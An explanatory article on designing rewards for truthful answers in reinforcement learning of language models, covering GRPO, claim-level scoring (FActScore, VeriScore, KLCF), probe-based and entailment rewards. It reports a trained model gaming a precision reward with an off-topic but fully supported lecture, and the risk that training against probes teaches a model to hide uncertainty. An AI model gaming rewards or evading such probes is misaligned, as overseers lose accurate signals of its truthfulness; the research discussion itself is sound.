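# Rewarding truthful answers when a question has many correct or partly correct answers

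## Why one answer key is not enough

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to predict text and later train it with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, a program called the grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the grader, which is usually a second language model.

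Some questions are easy to grade. A program can compare the answer to an equation with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. But many requests to chatbots are for a summary, an explanation, a list of options or advice on an unclear situation, and the rule is hard to apply to these because there is rarely a single correct answer to match.

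Even questions chosen to have a single correct answer sometimes don't. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each required to have one indisputable answer. Two people answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which they agreed. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of these and disagreed with the key 5.6% of the time. Half of the disagreements came from mistakes by that person or by the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the questions, came from real faults such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted each other. So roughly 3% of the keys were unsound, even though the questions were chosen to avoid this problem and checked about as carefully as anyone is likely to check them.

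### How a score changes a model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced a procedure that many later studies adopted, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model first produces a group of different answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 16. The grader scores each answer, and the procedure turns each score into an "advantage":

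advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and it caps how far any single update can go. Suppose only one answer in a group of four matches the key. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the matching answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true however many of the answers were wrong.

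GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this round of training. The penalty, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over the same words. *DeepSeekMath* presents this kind of penalty as the standard guard against over-optimisation, where rewards keep rising after quality has stopped improving. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a study of question answering, leaves it out. The rewards determine the direction in which training moves the model, and the penalty only limits how far it moves.

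A grader does damage when it scores a good answer below a worse one to the same question. If it scores every answer too high by the same amount, it does no damage, because the average rises with the scores. A single answer key can cause good answers to rank below worse ones in three ways.

### Three departures from a single key

Some questions are set-valued, meaning they have several distinct correct answers. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen, for whom a doctor could properly order either a complete blood count or a urinalysis. Suppose the answer key lists only the blood count, and the model proposes each test in two of its four answers. The blood-count answers get an advantage of +1 and the urinalysis answers get −1, so training suppresses the correct urinalysis answers just as strongly as it would suppress wrong ones.

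Answer keys in existing training data often omit valid answers. Zhang and colleagues had five search-equipped models answer each of 49,938 questions 16 times and set aside the answers equivalent to the key. Four other language models then voted on whether the retrieved evidence supported the most promising of the remaining answers. The researchers found further valid answers for 19.0% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those in MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each take several lookups to answer. These figures depend on how strict the vote is, and the researchers compared different thresholds with human judgment on samples of 100 answers.

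An answer can also be partly correct, or correct but incomplete. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) observes that an open-ended answer can take several valid forms and still meet only some of the request's requirements. A grader with one reference answer and two possible marks has to mark such answers either right or wrong, and it does so erratically. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one grader gave 0 to an essentially correct answer that lacked only secondary details, such as where a leiomyoma (a benign muscle tumour) usually occurs. The same grader gave 1 to an answer that matched only one of the four conditions in the reference.

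The problem is worse for longer texts, because nearly all of them mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences written by ChatGPT at the time contained 4.4 separate pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. If any error earns a text a score of zero, a biography with two thirds of its statements supported scores the same as one with a tenth supported. When every answer in a group scores zero, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

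Finally, a question may be underdetermined, meaning that the model has too little information to tell which answer is right. The same patient may have appendicitis or a kidney stone on the right side. Only one diagnosis is true, but the symptoms do not yet show which, and an answer key that lists only "appendicitis" rewards a lucky guess more than an honest statement that it could be either.

Sometimes a question has several correct answers because its wording is ambiguous. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined questions that people had typed into Google and found more than half of them ambiguous, often in ways that became clear only after some research. One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity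 was a loose reference to an event, as in that question (39%), followed by loosely specified properties (27%) and names that fit more than one person or thing (23%).

Evidence can also conflict. FActScore used Wikipedia as its standard of truth, but Wikipedia credited one film producer with a single award for a film in one place and several in another. When specialists disagree, a truthful answer reports the disagreement, but a key that contains only one side's view marks that answer wrong.

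The border between set-valued and underdetermined questions is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues call all their multi-answer questions ambiguous, whether a question has several readings or one reading with several right answers. The difference still matters for the reward, because either test is a good answer when the question is what to order, but an unqualified answer of "appendicitis" expresses more certainty than anyone present has.

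### Precision, recall, F1 and specificity

Most alternatives to the single key start from a finer unit than the whole answer. Researchers split the answer into atomic claims, short standalone statements that carry one piece of information each, and the grader looks for evidence on every one. A claim that the evidence backs is a supported claim. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define the two basic measures on this footing:

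- Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims in the answer.
- Recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the answer does contain.

Measuring precision requires only the answer and some evidence, but measuring recall also requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain. To build this list, Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents on the topic, extract the facts in them, have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its centrality to the topic, and keep the highest-ranked facts. An older shortcut sets a target number of facts, using the median number of claims produced by a collection of models. Jafari and colleagues seem right to object that how much a good answer should contain depends on the question and on what the person needs, and that the number of claims models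 typically produce is poor evidence of either.

The two measures can differ widely. The same researchers gave 200 varied requests for long answers to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its precision averaged 33.4% and its recall 7.2%.

F1 combines them into one number, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55, but its F1 is 0.18. F1 can also score a list of short answers. Zhang and colleagues reward a model by the F1 between the answers it lists and the valid answers they have collected, so leaving out a valid answer and padding the list with guesses both lower the reward.

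None of these measures directly captures specificity, or how much a claim rules out. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, note that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, but the usual answer key has only one level of detail. They order the correct answers from finest to coarsest and score accuracy and informativeness separately. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the level it matches, with the finest as 1, and λ sets how fast the score falls. With λ at 0.7, the full date scores 1, the year about 0.5 and the half-century about 0.25.

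When asked three times for Mark Bils's birth date, ChatGPT gave three different full dates, all in 1958, which was the correct year. A model that answered only "1958" each time would have been truthful, but a grader whose answer key listed only the full date would have marked it wrong.

### One biography, four answers

Short biographies are often used to test these measures. Min and colleagues built FActScore around requests of the form "Tell me a bio of" a named person because biographies consist of specific, checkable statements and leave little room for opinion. Those same qualities make biographies a fairly easy case.

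A good short biography of Leon Wildes might contain ten facts. He was an immigration lawyer, born in Pennsylvania in 1933. He studied law at New York University, founded a law firm in New York, and became national president of the immigration lawyers' association in 1970. He defended John Lennon and Yoko Ono against deportation, and during the case he uncovered an unpublished government practice of sparing some people from removal. He taught at the Cardozo School of Law and died in 2024. We can imagine four answers to a request for this biography.

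The short, correct answer makes three claims: Wildes was an immigration lawyer, he defended Lennon and Ono, and he died in 2024. The long answer makes twelve. It gets seven of the ten listed facts right, adds two true details about a play he co-produced and a documentary he appeared in, and gives the wrong birth year, the wrong law school and the wrong year for his presidency. The vague answer makes six true claims like "he lived in the twentieth century" and "he had some well-known clients". The last answer states that Wildes was an immigration lawyer, then makes 19 correct statements about immigration law.

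| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Listed facts covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Long, with a few errors | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| True but vague | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| True but off the subject | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If the reward is precision, the long answer scores lowest and the other three tie for first. GRPO would then reinforce the vague answer and the off-subject lecture on immigration law as strongly as the short correct answer. If the reward is the number of supported claims (the answer's detail level), the lecture scores highest, followed by the long, vague and short answers. Only the lecture scores above the average of 9.5, so it is the only answer that training would make more likely.

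Recall ranks the answers more sensibly, with the long answer first and the short one second, but it doesn't measure errors. Twenty more false claims in the long answer would leave its recall at 0.70. The vague answer gets low recall only because the list is specific. If one entry had been "he had well-known clients", the vague answer would have received credit for it.

Models do give answers like the fourth. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to give long factual answers and, in early experiments, asked it who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and highly precise, but nearly useless to anyone asking about him.

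F1 scores the long answer well above the short one, 0.72 to 0.46, but it is not obvious that it should. A reader who wants a first impression of Wildes may gladly accept three errors to get four more of the listed facts, while someone writing his obituary would not. F1 applies the same trade-off between errors and omissions for every reader, and its formula does not show that this trade-off is the right one.

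Researchers have proposed five main ways to reward such answers. The grader can check the answer claim by claim, compare it with a given source text, or score it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for the question. Gunjal and colleagues show that a single answer key is a rubric with one criterion. The grader can also give the whole answer one pass-or-fail mark. In the fifth method, the model offers several answers, each with a stated confidence, and is rewarded for the set. The advocates of these methods disagree about when a vague answer gets a higher reward than a specific one, whether better graders stop reward hacking (raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure), and whether higher-scoring models are more truthful.

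## Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer is rarely true or false as a whole, so it makes sense to score its claims separately. Min and colleagues, whose FActScore became the model for later methods, considered two ways of scoring whole sentences instead. A grader could give mixed sentences a third label, "partly supported", but people apply such a label subjectively and often disagree about it. Or the grader could count a sentence as supported only if every part of it is, but then a sentence with one error gets the same score as a sentence that is wrong throughout. Atomic claims avoid both problems, because a grader can answer yes or no for each one and the score reflects the number of errors.

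Scoring claim by claim also helps in training, because two long answers to the same question usually have different shares of supported claims, so the answers in a GRPO group seldom all get the same score.

Min and colleagues also argue that a grader should check each claim against a named source that readers trust, rather than try to settle whether the claim is true in general, since sources sometimes conflict. They state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly satisfy these assumptions, but nuanced or debatable material does not, and Min and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for it.

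### From text to score

Three systems account for most of the later work. FActScore came first, in 2023. In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) revised it again. All three extract atomic claims, retrieve evidence for each, label each claim and combine the labels into a score.

It is hard to extract claims that can be checked on their own. FActScore uses a language model to break up the text but leaves pronouns in place, so one extracted claim reads "His notable film credits include The Game," which is hard to search for without the person's name. SAFE therefore added two steps, one that rewrites vague references and one that checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that these steps were slow and expensive, and that the relevance check also discarded claims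 worth checking. Their own system, VeriScore, gives the extracting model up to three sentences before each sentence and one after it, so that the claims are self-contained when first extracted.

VeriScore also extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. The earlier systems extract everything, so an answer that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape can lose points for the comparison. Three people compared the claims SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Some statements lose their meaning when split into smaller facts. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

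FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia as evidence. SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead, which covers many more topics. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.

A language model then labels each claim. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it, and labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". When people labelled 320 claims by hand from the same kind of evidence, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. So most unsupported claims are inconclusive, and a reward based on these labels penalises an obscure true claim as heavily as a made-up one.

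The people who marked biographies for Min and colleagues could label a claim irrelevant, and the published scores count irrelevant claims as failures. The automatic version of FActScore drops this useful label and classifies claims only as "true" or "false". SAFE restored a relevance check, and VeriScore dropped it again.

The last step is to combine the labels. FActScore reports factual precision, averaged over the questions that the model answers, so abstaining does not lower the score. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%. Precision fell steeply for little-known people. It was also lower for claims late in an answer than for early ones, so a model can raise its precision by stopping sooner.

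The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human averages, but accurate averages are less useful for training than for comparing models. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller checker did, but the smaller checker often gave a more accurate average because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Errors that cancel over hundreds of biographies don't distort a comparison of two models. In GRPO, however, each answer's own score decides whether training reinforces it, and errors have little chance to cancel within a group of four answers.

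### Learning from pairs of answers

The first training studies scored a batch of answers beforehand to avoid running a slow grader during training. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to each question from a small Llama model, scored them with FActScore and preferred the answer with the higher precision in every pair.

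Llama 2 biographies averaged 13.5 correct claims and 6.5 incorrect ones after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 19.3 correct and 2.8 incorrect after preference training. On medical questions, correct claims rose from 10.7 to 13.3 and incorrect ones fell from 6.2 to 3.0. However, GPT-4, acting as judge, found the preference-trained model's text more fluent than the earlier model's in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

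The source of the preferred answers matters a great deal. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama 2 model access to retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model to prefer these answers over the ones it wrote without documents. Its score without documents fell to 23.5, and its errors per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When they instead used FActScore to choose both the preferred and the rejected answers from the model's own output, the score rose slightly, from 39.1 to 41.6. They argue that the retrieved answers contained facts the model had never learned, so training on them taught it to state details it didn't know.

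Lin and colleagues then trained a larger model on general requests. In their method, the model first decides whether a request calls for facts, so that fiction, such as a story about a pig on the moon, isn't fact-checked. For factual requests, the method adds preference pairs chosen by precision and discards any pair whose two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Compared with the usual training, this raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points. A judge model preferred the new answers 51.2% of the time on general requests, so helpfulness stayed about the same.

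### A reward for training as it happens

Chen and colleagues used claim-level scoring in online training, where the grader scores the model's new answers at every step. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was far too slow for online training. Chen and colleagues sent all of an answer's sentences to the extracting model at once, checked the claims in parallel and ran the searches without waiting for each to finish. With a pool of Llama 3.3 70B models on 32 GPUs, this cut the time to under five seconds.

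Let T be the number of claims in an answer and F the number that VeriScore finds supported. The reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, but the logarithm gives it diminishing returns. To compute the third, the base model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two answers is better. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

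The added 1 avoids division by zero, and it also changes which answers score best:

| Supported claims | Precision, F/T | Smoothed precision, F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The answer that gives a single safe fact scores highest of the three under plain precision but lowest under the smoothed version, which ranks the answer with 30 claims first.

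Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on six collections of questions that call for long factual answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the detail level rose from 23.5 to 29.0 supported claims per answer. GPT-4o, comparing the new answers with the base model's, preferred the new ones 54.4% of the time. These figures belong to a version with λ set to zero, so the headline model had no explicit reward for detail. The other versions show what each term does:

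| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, comparison | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
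| All three, detail weighted more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only run produced more supported claims than the base model did, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for precision will learn to give short answers. The formula explains much of this. Suppose an answer already has F supported claims out of T, and one more claim would be supported with probability q. Adding it raises the expected plain precision only if q is greater than F/T, but raises the expected smoothed precision if q is greater than F/(T + 1). After one correct claim, a second can't raise the expected plain precision, but it raises the expected smoothed precision if it is more likely than not to be supported. So the shortcut that Chen and colleagues describe, giving a single correct fact and nothing more, doesn't earn the highest score under their own formula.

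For long answers, the added 1 hardly matters. When 27 of 30 claims are supported, the threshold is 0.90 without smoothing and 0.87 with it. The rest of the explanation is probably that the model had so much room to improve. When only about half of an answer's claims are supported, adding a claim that is clearly more likely than not to be supported raises the score, with or without smoothing. The model could therefore gain both by dropping its wildest guesses and by adding claims it was fairly sure of, and it did both. A model that started at 95% precision would have much less reason to add anything.

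The same rule explains what went wrong. The claims most likely to pass are general and well documented, and neither of the first two terms measures whether they answer the question. With precision alone, the win rate fell to 43.5%. With the detail term added, precision and detail both improved again, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model was adding general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues give the example of the immigration-law lecture in reply to "Who is Leon Wildes?"

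The comparison with a reference answer brought the win rate back above 50%, but it is a weak safeguard against an extreme case. Among the four invented Wildes biographies from the previous section, the lecture scores 0.95 under the headline weights, since all 20 of its claims are supported. The short correct answer scores 0.75 and the long one 0.69, and beating the reference answer would raise these scores only to 0.85 and 0.79. With μ at 0.1, the comparison can overturn a lead in smoothed precision of at most 0.1. It presumably worked in practice because complete digressions were rare and many choices were between answers with closer scores.

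The last row of the table shows how sensitive the balance is. At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as beating the reference answer. The model nearly doubled its detail level, and its win rate dropped below half.

Chen and colleagues also report that DPO gave almost the same precision as their online method, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. That comparison favors online training, because they chose the DPO pairs by precision without testing relevance. The fairer comparison is with the precision-only online run. It still did better than DPO, but by a smaller margin, with a win rate of 43.5% and 30.0 supported claims to DPO's 25.7.

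No people checked these results. Chen and colleagues used their faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for the final tests, so the reward and the test are based on the same idea of a supported claim. A later attempt to reproduce the gains failed (see the section on whether higher scores mean more truthful answers).

### The missing list of facts

Claim-level scoring is weakest at measuring recall, which requires a full list of the relevant facts, because nobody has such a list for most questions. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but reports her removal from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and became queen.

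SAFE replaced the list with a number, K. An answer with F supported claims gets a recall of F/K, or full recall if F is at least K. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision. VeriScore kept the measure and set K for each type of question to the median number of claims that a collection of models produced. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, but sets K to the median number of supported claims.

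The choice of K can change a score substantially. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. *FactAlign* (2024) used a K of 100. A more serious problem is that K concerns only how much an answer contains, regardless of its subject. With K at 10, the lecture on immigration law gets a perfect F1@K of 1.00, while the long biography gets 0.82, the vague one 0.75 and the short correct one 0.46. SAFE's relevance check might catch the lecture, but VeriScore has no such check.

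Chen and colleagues reject K as "semi-arbitrary" and report F, the number of supported claims. Their main objection, which Jafari and colleagues share, is that K relies on a median of what models happen to write. They also object that recall computed with K can exceed 1, but the formula Song and colleagues published caps it at 1. F has the same weakness as K, which is why the lecture scored highest on F in the previous section. F also has no cap, so the longer of two equally precise answers always scores higher.

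*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method that draws up a checklist for each question from claims the base model can already produce. The base model answers the question eight times, with settings that encourage variety. A second model extracts the claims from all eight answers, and a third checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist.

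During training the grader compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives two rewards:

- recall = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- checklist precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted)

Neither reward covers claims that are not on the checklist, so Li and colleagues add a third, the average score that a small "truthfulness model" gives to all the claims in the answer. In their best version, the first two rewards each have a weight of 0.25 and the third has a weight of 0.5. They also include smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

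Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained directly from its pre-trained state, and its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70. On LongWiki, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles, recall rose only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while precision rose from 0.44 to 0.55.

A second set of experiments is more informative, because it compares the checklist with simpler rewards. It started from a version of the same model already fine-tuned to reason at length:

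| Reward | LongWiki F1 | LongFact F1 | Factory F1 | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.494 | 0.507 | 0.175 | – |
| FActScore | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 | 79.3% |

Most of the improvement over FActScore comes from rewarding quantity in some form. The checklist clearly beats the simple count on LongWiki, barely beats it on LongFact, and doesn't beat it on Factory, a set of especially hard questions. These F1 scores all use a fixed K, so they favor longer answers and can't show whether the checklist improved the choice of facts, though the higher win rate suggests that it may have.

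Li and colleagues say that rewarding FActScore alone consistently sacrifices recall, but in their own results recall fell only on LongWiki, from 0.50 to 0.47, and rose very slightly on the other two sets. Together with Chen and colleagues' precision-only run and Tian and colleagues' earlier results, this suggests that precision rewards don't always shorten answers. Their effect depends on how accurate the model is to begin with and how easily it can find more claims that pass the check.

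A checklist made from the base model's own answers can include only facts that appear in those answers. If none of the eight sampled biographies of Leon Wildes mentions the unpublished government practice that he uncovered, the model isn't penalized for leaving it out. Checking the list against Wikipedia removes false items but doesn't add missing ones. Li and colleagues accept this trade-off because they want the model to express what it has learned and nothing more. This is a reasonable choice, given what happened when Lin and colleagues rewarded facts their model hadn't learned. But recall against such a list measures only how much of what the model has learned appears in its answer, so a model that has learned little can still get a perfect score.

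### Graders that do not search

Checking every claim in every answer by search requires many searches, so several groups have looked for ways to grade claims without searching. Tian and colleagues used the model's own confidence. They turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and had the model answer it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the chance that an answer is right if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training on these scores cut the errors in Llama 2's biographies from 6.5 to 3.7 per biography, but it also cut correct claims from 13.5 to 12.7. Training on FActScore's scores had done better on both measures. The confidence method also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

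A separate reward model trained to predict a fact-checker's verdict can also be wrong about facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that on subjects it knows little about, a reward model defaults to the verdict that was common among the unfamiliar examples in its training data. It approves unfamiliar claims if those examples were mostly true and rejects them if they were mostly false.

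Approving a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. If the reward model rejects a true claim, the language model learns to leave out something it could have said. If it approves a false claim, an answer that includes the falsehood scores higher than an otherwise identical answer that omits it, so training teaches the language model to make things up. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a reward model that errs towards rejection, which they call conservative. They train it on answers from the same pre-trained model it is built on. Those answers are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learns to give low scores there.

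The tests used biographies and plots of books and films. FActScore labelled the training answers, with +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. Under this scoring, stating a fact raises the expected reward only if the fact has more than a 60% chance of being right, however accurate the rest of the answer is. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2's answers. The other was trained on GPT-3.5's and greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. Llama 2 models trained with the two reward models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false ones.

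KLCF's truthfulness model is trained in much the same way, on claims that the base model made and Wikipedia supported or refuted. Using this model and the checklist instead of search, KLCF graded each answer in about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore, but it first needed 20 hours of preparation. The checklist is still needed, because with the truthfulness model as the only factual reward, precision on LongWiki rose from 0.44 to 0.72 but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and the trained model won only 37% of comparisons on LongFact. This reward is a plain average over claims, without the added 1 in Chen and colleagues' formula, so an answer with a single safe claim gets full marks.

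In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes instead. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes text. That activity may reflect doubt about a claim even when the model states it confidently. The researchers took long answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B, had a stronger model with web search label the claims, and trained probes to reproduce the labels.

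Their reward applies to repairs, not to the long answer itself. One probe finds the factual claims in the text, and a second estimates which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and staying on topic. Prasad and colleagues estimate that reward computation for the first 300 steps of training costs about $3,800, compared with roughly $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

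Most of the reported 58% reduction in false claims depends on keeping the probes running while the model answers. Inserting repairs into the text as the model writes makes the rest of the answer more careful, which accounts for about 35 points of the reduction. The repairs themselves account for 13 points, and only 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, the carry-over effect of inserting repairs gave a reduction of about 25 points even with the untrained model. The 10-point improvement did not come from saying less, since the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6.

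Training a model against a probe might make its uncertainty harder to detect instead of reducing its errors. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change the text being scored but not the model whose internal activity the probes measured. The probes worked equally well on the trained model, which suggests that it had not learned to evade them. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might still lead it to do so.

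## Checking an answer against a source text

Some requests come with a source text, such as an article to summarise or the transcript of a medical consultation to write up, and everything in the answer should come from that text. Advocates of grading against the source think the grader should check only whether the source entails the answer. The grader then doesn't need to decide what is true in general, or to search the web as claim-by-claim graders do.

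A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. Researchers train classifiers to recognise this relation, a task called natural language inference. The classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. To check an answer against a source, researchers use the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The order matters because a good summary leaves out parts of the source, so it doesn't entail the source even though the source entails it. Swapping the two measures how much of the source the summary covers.

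Suppose the source is: "Leon Wildes defended John Lennon and Yoko Ono against deportation. During the case he uncovered an unpublished government practice of sparing some people from removal." It makes two main claims. Three possible summaries fare as follows:

| Summary | Does the source entail it? | Source claims it covers |
|---|---|---|
| While defending Lennon and Ono against deportation, Wildes uncovered an unpublished government practice of sparing some people from removal. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
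| Wildes, who was born in Pennsylvania, defended Lennon and Ono against deportation. | No | 1 of 2 |
| Wildes worked on a deportation case. | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The second summary is true, but the source doesn't mention Pennsylvania, so the check rejects it, just as it would reject a false birthplace. This is reasonable for a consultation note, where a doctor needs to know that everything in the note came up in the consultation. The check also accepts any error that the summary copies from the source, so it measures truthfulness only to the extent that the source is accurate.

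The third summary passes although it contains almost no information. A summary that passes will always still pass if a claim in it is replaced with a weaker one that follows from it (see the section on when a vague answer earns more than a specific one).

### The first entailment rewards

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a small network to summarise news articles with two rewards, which they used in alternate batches to avoid weighting them. The first was a version of ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, with extra weight for words that another model rated as important. The second was the average probability that the reference summary entailed each sentence of the generated summary.

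They used the reference as the premise because the classifier did worse with whole articles. They reasoned that the article entails the reference, and therefore everything the reference entails. The method works only if the reference is faithful to the article, and it penalises accurate sentences about anything the reference leaves out. They also multiplied the entailment score by the summary's length divided by the reference's length, to stop very short sentences from scoring too well.

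The entailment reward raised the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%. In 100 comparisons with an earlier system, human judges rated the two-reward model's summaries more relevant 55 times and less relevant 34 times. That result doesn't separate the effect of the entailment reward from that of the word-importance reward.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the article itself as the premise. They first trained Google's T5 models on reference summaries, then continued with this reward:

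reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the article entails the summary) + α × log(summary's probability under the earlier model ÷ its probability under the current model)

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, and α sets its weight. The main tests used XSum, a collection of BBC articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the reference summary, and the rest is the source. Earlier research had found that the sources entailed only 20% of these references, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

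Three people judged each of 100 summaries from the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters:

| Training | Grader: entailed | People: supported | People: salient | People: concise | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

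The human judges were much stricter than the grader, partly because they were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. But with α at 0.1, the grader's figure rose by 31 points and the judges' by 29, so most of the improvement was real.

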